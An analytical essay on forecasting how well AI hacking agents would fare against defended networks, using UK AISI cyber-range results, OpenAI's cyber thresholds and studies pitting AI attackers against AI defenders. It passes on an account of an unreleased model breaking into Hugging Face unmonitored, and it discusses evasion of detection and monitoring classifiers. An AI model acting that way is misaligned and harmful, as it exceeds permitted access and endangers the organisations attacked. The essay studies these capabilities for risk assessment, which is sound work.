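# Forecasting AI success against defended targets from tests without defenders

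## What a test without defenders can and cannot tell a forecaster

In an undefended test of an AI system, nothing detects, blocks or responds to what the system does. For example, a hacking agent might work through a simulated company network with no security staff, a game-playing program might face familiar kinds of opponents, or a driverless car might drive around a closed course. When a system succeeds in such a test, forecasters have to judge what that implies for settings where someone resists.

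In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, made by the company Anthropic, was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI left open when a model will take over a defended network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

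### Four conditions

The answer depends on what "guarded" means. AISI's April network, a simulation called The Last Ones, is an example of the undefended condition.

A hardened target is a system whose owners have configured it to resist attack, with up-to-date patches, restricted access and protective software, whether or not anyone is watching it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated network of this type. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately include a way to compromise it. Zorz (2026) therefore calls it hardened in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Both differences are in how the network is built, and hardening alone can block an intruder repeatedly without anyone noticing.

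An active defender is a person or AI agent who watches the system during an attack and responds. OpenAI set up this kind of defence in 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Nobody had been monitoring that model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now runs classifiers over every token (a word or piece of a word) that its most capable models process in training, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An intruder facing this kind of defence has to finish before the defender responds or avoid triggering an alert.

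The last condition is an adaptive opponent, who studies a particular AI system and changes strategy to beat it, whereas a security team may treat every intruder alike. OpenAI tests for this with the model as the target. One evaluation gives the model a fixed set of trick prompts to see whether any of them draws out harmful help. In another, automated attackers probe the model, read its answers and adjust over several turns. Several conditions can also apply at once. A bank, for example, may have hardened machines, a night shift watching them and an analyst who has studied the latest model.

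### The success gap and the lag

A forecaster may want to estimate the success gap or the lag. The success gap is the difference between one system's success rate in an undefended test and its success rate against a defended target at the same point in time. If a model takes over an unguarded network in 60% of attempts and a guarded copy of it in 15%, the gap is 45 percentage points. The lag is the time between the first success in an undefended test and the first success of the same kind against a defended target, and it usually spans several generations of systems.

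A forecaster can't infer the lag from the gap, or the gap from the lag. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on Zero Energy, and the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Someone who had seen only Sol's failures would have been right that Sol was not capable of the task, but could not have told from them how soon a successor would be. A small gap can also go with a long lag if the people who have the model have no reason to attack the target or no permission to test on it.

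Based on AISI's two announcements, the lag from a weakly defended simulated network to Zero Energy was a little under eight months. This figure is rough, partly because it is measured between publication dates, which may be weeks or months after the tests. AISI also built Zero Energy after April, so no model could have beaten it then, and a model may have passed AISI's other ranges of intermediate difficulty sooner. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the lag reflects the models' capability, not what a member of the public could do with the released product. The success gap can't be calculated from the two announcements because different models faced the two networks.

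If a model takes over an undefended network in 30% of attempts, it is fair to assume that the same model under the same settings would take over a defended one less often, since a defender seldom helps an attacker. But a newer model or a larger token budget could raise the success rate. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit. A later version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimates are also imprecise. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

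### Who is missing from the test

When the AI is the attacker, the test leaves out the people who could lock an account or disconnect a machine partway through an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Defenders can also prevent further attempts. On an undefended network, an attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If defenders are watching, the first failure may alert them and be the last attempt.

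Defenders also change which skills matter. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, sorted its short challenges into three domains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% in evasion. Evasion should matter most when somebody is watching, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the other two domains would have overestimated Astra's improvement in it. This is thin evidence, because there are only 22 of these challenges.

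When the AI is the player or the driver, the test leaves out the people who would try to make it fail. They can do this by choosing the situations the system meets, without interrupting anything. A game-playing program may beat its usual opponents without having faced one who spent a week looking for a position it misplays. Nobody on a closed course steps in front of the car to find out whether it always brakes. Driving is a milder case than a game because most people on a public street don't want a car to crash, though some will take advantage of a cautious car.

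### Average success and the worst case

An opponent who picks the situations can make an average score nearly useless, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose the test uses a pool of opponents who play scissors 70% of the time, rock 20% and paper 10%. Three agents take the test. The first plays each move a third of the time, the second plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and the third always plays rock.

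| Agent | Against scissors | Against rock | Against paper | Average in the test | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 60% of the time | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.24 | −0.4 |
| Always rock | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.60 | −1 |

Always playing rock is the best possible reply to this pool, and training that rewarded wins against the pool would push an agent towards it. An opponent who spots the habit plays paper and wins every round. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much more such an opponent can win against it than against perfect play. The agent with the best test score is therefore the worst one to send against somebody who has studied it. This example is designed so that every gain in the average score worsens the worst-case score, whereas real systems can improve on both at once. Even so, nobody could work out the worst-case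 score of −1 from the average of +0.60.

Repeated attempts widen the difference. In its test with adaptive attackers, OpenAI counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. If the attempts were independent and the model avoided giving unsafe help in each with probability *p*, it would do so in all *n* with probability *pⁿ*. In OpenAI's separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time on average. At that rate, a system would resist all of 100 independent attempts 81% of the time, and all of 1,000 only 12% of the time. Attackers who learn from each failure should need fewer attempts to succeed.

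### Time horizons and doubling times

Forecasting a lag requires a measure of how fast AI systems are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. For example, AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon's doubling time was 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

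A horizon that starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. If it starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 32 minutes after 4.7 months and just over an hour after 9.4. Reaching 20 hours, AISI's estimate of how long The Last Ones would take a person, requires a little over six doublings, or about 29 months at the faster rate and 50 at the slower.

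Mythos Preview completed those 20 hours of work far earlier than that, partly because it was ahead of the trend. But the comparison was also unfair, because a time horizon depends on the success rate and token budget used to measure it. The network test allowed forty times as many tokens, and success in 3 of 10 attempts is much easier to reach than 80%.

AISI's tasks are also becoming too short to measure further progress. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit. The tasks vary in length but not in how strongly a defender resists. A defender might only lengthen an attack by forcing the attacker to go slowly, and a few more doublings of the horizon would make up for that. But a longer horizon would not help if the defender ended the attack outright. AISI acknowledges that its evidence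 does not show how these capabilities will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### What "hardened" means in OpenAI's thresholds

A forecast also needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. AI developers' safety policies seem to offer such events, because they name capabilities that oblige the company to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

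A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out novel attacks, end to end, against "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, keeps the 2025 wording almost unchanged but no longer describes the model in the first condition as "tool-augmented".

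The threshold table does not define "hardened". It does not list the protections a target must have or specify whether anyone must be monitoring it. It also gives no number for "many", no required success rate, and no limit on time or cost. An April 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the High threshold "sounds pretty vague". OpenAI's own paraphrases do not make it more precise. OpenAI explained High in terms of "well-defended systems" in a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, and explained Critical in terms of "well-protected" ones in September 2026. A reader could easily take "well-defended" to include a security team, though "hardened" does not imply one.

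We have to infer the word's practical meaning from how OpenAI applied it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was. It based this decision partly on benchmarks and partly on laboratory tests in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official version. It compromised the kernel, in a hardened configuration, in less than 12 hours. OpenAI describes no defender trying to stop the model, so of the four conditions, these tests fit the hardened but unwatched one.

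Irregular examined the same model and saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the hardest class. This need not contradict OpenAI's result, since OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours with up to 64 subagents. Irregular does not define "fully hardened" either, so a question such as "Will an AI system compromise a hardened target by the end of 2026?" could resolve as yes on OpenAI's evidence and no on Irregular's.

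OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the threshold's wording may change. A forecaster who uses the threshold would do well to name the version, list the protections the target must have and state whether anyone will be monitoring the target.

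## Comparing the test with the target: the UK's weakly defended and hardened cyber ranges

Forecasting from a test starts with comparing it to the target, one feature at a time. Two of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) serve as an example. The Last Ones is weakly defended, while Zero Energy is hardened but unwatched.

### Nine features to compare

Starting access is where the attacker begins, which may be outside the network or on a machine inside it. A planted route is a chain of weaknesses that the builders leave in place so that the range has at least one solution. Patching and protective software affect how many other routes exist. Size and clutter also matter. Every forgotten server or careless employee may give an intruder an opening, but a bigger network is also harder to navigate.

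The penalty for raising alarms and the human response determine whether an attacker can make mistakes and still succeed. A test can penalize alarms without a human response, for example by ending an attempt at the first serious alert. The last two features belong to the AI system. Its compute budget, usually a cap on tokens, limits how long it can keep trying. Its safeguards, training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, may stop it from attempting the attack.

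The table below lists these features for the two ranges, as described by AISI and Zorz. The last column is for an idealised company, which a forecaster would replace with the organisations the question is about.

| Feature | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Inside the network | Intended: outside, with no login. Actual: direct access to internal services | Outside |
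| Planted route | Yes | No | No |
| Patching | Vulnerable by design | Updates from before September 2026 | Up to date |
| Protective software | None | Automated, but with some Windows protections off | Automated, with everything on |
| Penalty for raising alarms | None | None beyond what the software blocks | Loss of access |
| Human response | None | None | Security team |
| Size and clutter | Small | Small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Large, with all of these |
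| Compute budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens | Whatever the attacker can pay for |
| Model safeguards | Not specified | Off | Depends on how the attacker got the model |

A single row can decide the outcome, so it would be a mistake to count the rows in which the test is easier. If a security team disconnects every intruder within an hour, the other eight rows hardly matter. It is also better to leave a cell open than to guess. For instance, AISI's April announcement doesn't mention whether Mythos Preview's safeguards were on, and the practice in December is only weak evidence of the practice in April.

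### The Last Ones

AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises in which the attacker exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had also begun to build its own ranges because these exercises were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The Last Ones partly fixed the first two problems, but it had no monitoring.

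An attacker takes over this range in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The US security company SpecterOps designed and built AISI's early ranges, according to an AISI testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. In April, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, but the abstract of its paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives an estimate of 14 hours. The difference is about half a doubling (log₂(20/14) ≈ 0.51). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, switching between the estimates would move a time-horizon forecast by 2.4 months.

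Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts in April and averaged 22 steps over the ten, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting only full takeovers would have shown no progress before April, even though the average number of steps completed had been rising for a year and a half. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

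Full takeovers can appear suddenly because a long attack needs every step to work. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally difficult and that a model had one try at each. A model with a 96.3% chance of success per step would then finish 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. The real steps are not equally difficult. If they were, Mythos Preview's unsuccessful attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average, not 18, so the later steps are probably harder. Estimates of how long the steps would take a human expert fit this. The best run in AISI's research paper completed 22 of the 32 steps but covered only about 6 of the 14 expert hours, which leaves about 8 hours for the last ten steps.

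In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's increase from three completions to six might be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, results at least this far apart would occur 37% of the time, calculated with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples.

### How the token budget affects the result

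*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at different token budgets. The number of completed steps grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of a plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

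A test with a small token budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. But a better model can help far more than a bigger budget. Opus 4.6 went from an average of 9.8 steps to 16 when its budget rose tenfold to 100 million tokens. If each further tenfold increase had added as many steps, it would have needed several hundred times that budget to average all 32. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps three times with 100 million tokens.

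### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the research paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got beyond three. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April either. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

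The warning was justified, because by May the later version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster who knew where the April attempts stopped would have been less surprised than one who knew only that they had failed. A model's name is also not enough to identify it in a record of results, since Anthropic gave both versions the same name.

AISI expected that ranges without defences, such as these two, would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In April it therefore announced plans for new ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response and endpoint detection, which is software on each machine that looks for signs of an attack.

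### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range that AISI presented on 1 December, delivered part of this plan. Its machines run protective software, but it has no human monitoring and no incident response. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, again with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that the builders worked out who might attack it and how, and chose protections accordingly.

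According to Zorz, the network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. A model started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

AISI planted no route through the network, so it could not be sure in advance that one existed. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. Success is easier to interpret, and is better evidence than success on The Last Ones, where the builders had guaranteed a solution. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their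 own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

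| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rates of the two Astra models are too high to show any difference between them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost 39% as much. Once a model succeeds in every run, time and cost are better measures of further progress.

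News reports often led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of its twelve runs was almost three times as long. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with making one. The five months is not an estimate of how long a human attacker would need.

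A larger token budget does not explain the success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have stayed within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The comparison is rough because companies divide text into tokens differently.

### Confidence intervals for the two ranges

The range of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones is a 95% confidence interval, which covers the true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed one. The exact Clopper-Pearson method excludes any true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

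For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is 6.7%, because at that true rate three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 65.2%, where three or fewer would be equally rare. For 12 out of 12 there is no higher result to consider, so the upper limit is 100%. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which twelve successes in a row have a probability of 2.5%:

*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735.

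| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

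Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would make its interval 62% to 99.8%. Leaving the run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model.

The intervals assume that the attempts were independent, and they apply only to further attempts on the same network. Most forecasts are about other networks, and the twelve successful runs on Zero Energy cover only one hardened network. If we treat Zero Energy as a random draw from all networks of its kind and ask what share of them GPT-6.2 Astra could take over, the same method gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Few people would be that uncertain, because they know other things about the model and about networks. But that knowledge doesn't come from the number of runs, and testing on five different networks would add more information than sixty further runs on Zero Energy would.

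### Flaws and omissions in the Zero Energy test

A router fault affected every run of Zero Energy, so repeating the test didn't remove the error. The fault gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. They should have had to break into the outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal services directly, though without login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers this equivalent to "assumed compromise", a test that begins after the attacker has gained a foothold. The Last Ones began that way by design, so the fault removed one of the main intended differences between the two ranges.

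To forecast an attack from outside, we also need the chance of getting a foothold. If that chance is *f* and the chance of taking over the network from there is *t*, the attack succeeds with probability *f* × *t*. If *f* is 40% and GPT-6.2 Astra always takes over the network from a foothold, the attack would succeed 40% of the time. If *t* is at the lower limit of its confidence interval, the attack would succeed 29% of the time. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the range, which would let us estimate *f* and *t* separately.

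AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. One was Credential Guard, which isolates stored login details from the rest of the system. The machines' software updates dated from before September. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, so the machines were at least ten weeks behind. This would matter if the models depended on a flaw that a later update fixed. Many real organisations are just as far behind, but most people wouldn't call them well defended.

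Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded with the router repaired, and the same probability for each of the other two corrections, adding the missing protections and applying the updates. If the three judgements were independent, the probability that the success would survive all three corrections would be only 51% (0.8³). Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can manage without one weakness is more likely to manage without another, and the Astra models had shown that they could look for routes of their own. AISI could test this directly by running the models on a repaired version of the range.

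The lack of a security team is harder to adjust for. Nobody investigated alerts or disconnected machines, though a median run of 15.4 hours would have given a team plenty of time to do both. The results can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once someone noticed it. Irregular also found almost no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in avoiding detection. Measuring a security team's effect properly requires tests with active defenders, which no adjustment to the Zero Energy figures can replace.

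The disabled safeguards matter only for some forecasts. OpenAI's ordinary customers have a version that refuses or limits help with hacking, and approved security professionals have a more permissive version, whose use the company monitors. For forecasts about someone who steals the model or a government with full access to it, a test without safeguards is more relevant.

Other omissions have less obvious effects. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. Thesis9 notes that the small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models only had to gain control, not steal data or cause damage.

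In some ways the test was harder than a real attack would be, because the models had no internet access and no human expert to help when they got stuck. AISI thinks that a person steering the model, a bigger budget or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) could all improve the results, so it says readers should treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the network as AISI ran it, but the models might do worse on a network with the fault repaired and every protection on, especially if a security team were also defending it.

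AISI nevertheless says the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, so the institute evidently counts a network as hardened even if nobody is monitoring it.

### The eight months between the announcements

The lag of just under eight months between the two announcements is only a rough figure, and the dates in between show how rough.

On 7 August, almost four months before AISI's result, OpenAI said that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company had also slowed the model's release. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The table counts months from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

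| Event in 2026 | Date | Months since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3 to 4 |
| OpenAI says Astra may be at the Critical level | 7 August | 4.0 |
| OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4.9 |
| AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 10–13 November | 7.1 |
| AISI publishes the results | 1 December | 7.8 |

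If the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI unveiled in September could already take over Zero Energy, the interval shrinks from 7.8 months to 4.9. If the version that OpenAI had evaluated by 7 August could do it, the interval is at most four months. Thesis9 puts the interval at "around five months", which does not match AISI's announcements but happens to match GPT-6 Astra's release. The starting date is also too late, because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Moving the start back would lengthen the interval, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

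Much of the interval is construction time, because AISI built Zero Energy after the April announcement. If the five months of work had started on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they would have ended on 7 September, four days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had built the range faster, it would have reported a shorter interval. Statisticians call such an observation left-censored, meaning that the event may have become possible at any time before anyone could observe it. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, as one would expect if the capability had arrived before the test. The result still surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

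Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, from September, always did. With no results in between, we can't tell whether the success rate would have climbed gradually through 20% and 50% or jumped, and we can't date the change more precisely than between those two models. If Sol could have succeeded with more tokens or a better prompt, the capability was already there by July. Sol is also now the name of OpenAI's cheaper product line, so part of the difference between the models may come from their size or price rather than their generation.

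Models from other companies might have succeeded even earlier. AISI has not yet reported how any of them perform on Zero Energy, including the later version of Mythos Preview that completed both older ranges in May. If that version succeeded, the interval would shrink to a month or two.

Even an exact interval could not be converted into a rate of progress without an assumption about how much the two ranges differ in difficulty. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder but cannot say by how much. Eight months would mean faster progress if the difference in difficulty were large than if it were small.

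A forecaster collecting past cases could reasonably record this one as "under eight months from the first announced success, and quite possibly under five". The entry should also state that the attacker started with a foothold and that nobody was watching the network.

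## Measuring what defenders change: the same attacker with and without opposition

A paired comparison can measure how a security team would change the results of a test such as Zero Energy. Testers run the same AI system in the same environment with and without a defender. The success gap is the difference between the two success rates.

Comparing two different networks gives a much less useful figure. Suppose a model takes over undefended network A in 60% of attempts and defended network B in 15%, and would take over B in 20% of attempts if nobody defended it. The 45-point difference then has two parts:

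60 − 15 = (60 − 20) + (20 − 15).

The design of network B accounts for 40 points of the drop from 60% to 15%, and the defender for only 5. Someone who knew only those two percentages might attribute the whole drop to the defender.

For a fair comparison, testers have to keep the model, its goal, starting access, token budget and time limit the same. They also have to repeat both conditions, because results vary from run to run. If the true success rate is *p*₁ without a defender and *p*₂ with one, and there are *n* attempts in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the measured rates is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*]. For true rates of 60% and 15%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±38 percentage points with ten attempts per condition and ±17 with fifty.

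Fewer attempts are enough if the attacker wins every undefended attempt and loses every defended one. If the defender made no difference and half the attempts succeeded, Fisher's exact test gives a 10% chance of a split this extreme with three attempts of each kind, and a 3% chance with four.

### Built-in security controls on and off

*CyberPersistBench* (September 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. It compares their results on 128 tasks with the target systems' built-in security controls off and on. With three tries per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 52 tasks (40.6%) with the controls off and 17 (13.3%) with them on, a drop of 27 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 38). The other agents' success rates also fell, by 13 to 30 points. Agents often mistook a security block for an ordinary error.

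*CyberPersistBench* calls these controls "active defenses", but nobody watches the systems or responds to the agents. The 27 points are therefore the effect of hardening, not of an active defender.

### An AI defender on four networks

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested an AI attacker on four simulated networks, with and without AI defenders (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, April 2026). The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was given its objectives and a starting point but no map of the network. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

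The defender reads system logs and network traffic at intervals. It can block traffic, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. It starts with a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools.

Two of the networks come from MHBench, an open-source platform. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. The researchers tried three placements of the defender:

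- a single defender on one machine, chosen as a likely bottleneck for the attack
- a separate defender on every machine
- one central defender with full access to all the machines

The other two networks came from the company CYBER RANGES, which runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One simulates a technology company, and the other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The researchers call them the enterprise and military networks. On both networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, and success meant gaining full control of machines.

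| Network | Defender | Without defender | With defender | Runs without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | On one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | 1 / 2 |
| MHBench, 6 machines | On every machine, or central | 6 of 6 flags | None | 1 / 4 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | On one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | 1 / 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | On every machine, or central | 20 of 30 flags | None | 1 / 4 |
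| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 2 / 1 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min | 2 / 1 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 h | None in 6 h 53 min | 4 / 1 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 h | None in 4 h 39 min | 4 / 1 |

We assumed one run per configuration when counting MHBench runs, because the paper gives a single result for each and mentions no repeats. Where the table combines configurations, the runs used different placements or defender models. No defended configuration has more than one run, so we can't tell how much luck affected each result.

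Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in their introduction that attacker success fell from 100% to 0% on both MHBench networks. On the 30-machine network, however, the attacker captured only two thirds of the flags even without defenders. The defenders stopped it there by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company's staff could not have used the network either, and the test did not penalize the defenders for this.

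A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker could go through similar, unguarded machines. On the 30-machine network, the attacker captured between 18 and 21 flags when this defender was placed in each of three positions, compared with 20 when there was no defender.

On the enterprise network, Opus 4.6 as defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and made the attack take almost three times as long. But this comparison uses the undefended session in which the attacker did better. In the other undefended session, crashing workstations held the attacker back, and it captured six machines, the same number as in the defended run. The attacker still won the defended run by gaining control of the system that manages the company's accounts. In this comparison, the defender therefore had a large effect on time, an uncertain effect on the number of machines captured and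 no effect on the final outcome, so a forecaster has to decide which of these to predict.

The attacker did as well against alias2-mini as in its better undefended session. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But alias2-mini did not secure the parts of the network that mattered, and in the fourth hour it accidentally locked itself out.

On the military network, the attacker took 16 machines without defenders and none with them, but the undefended attacks lasted about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended run lasted seven hours. It would be fairer to compare the defended run with the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and in which the attacker took only three machines.

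Even that difference could be due to chance. The alias2-mini defender on this network never detected the attacker and put its blocking rules on the wrong machine. The researchers attribute the result mainly to protections that were already in place. In effect, this was another undefended run of about the same length as the first, and the attacker captured nothing. The Opus 4.6 defender did respond effectively, detecting the attack after 32 minutes and containing it 16 minutes later.

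Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results by saying that defences reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. They get the 55% by dividing the six enterprise machines by eleven. The range leaves out less effective defences, including the single-machine placements and alias2-mini's failed defence of the enterprise network.

### Twenty more runs on two of the networks

In June, an overlapping team returned to the enterprise and military networks to test whether an AI attacker could imitate known state-backed hacking groups (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). They gave Opus 4.6 profiles of five different groups and ran each profile on both networks against both defender models. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

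| Network | Defender | Machines captured in the five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
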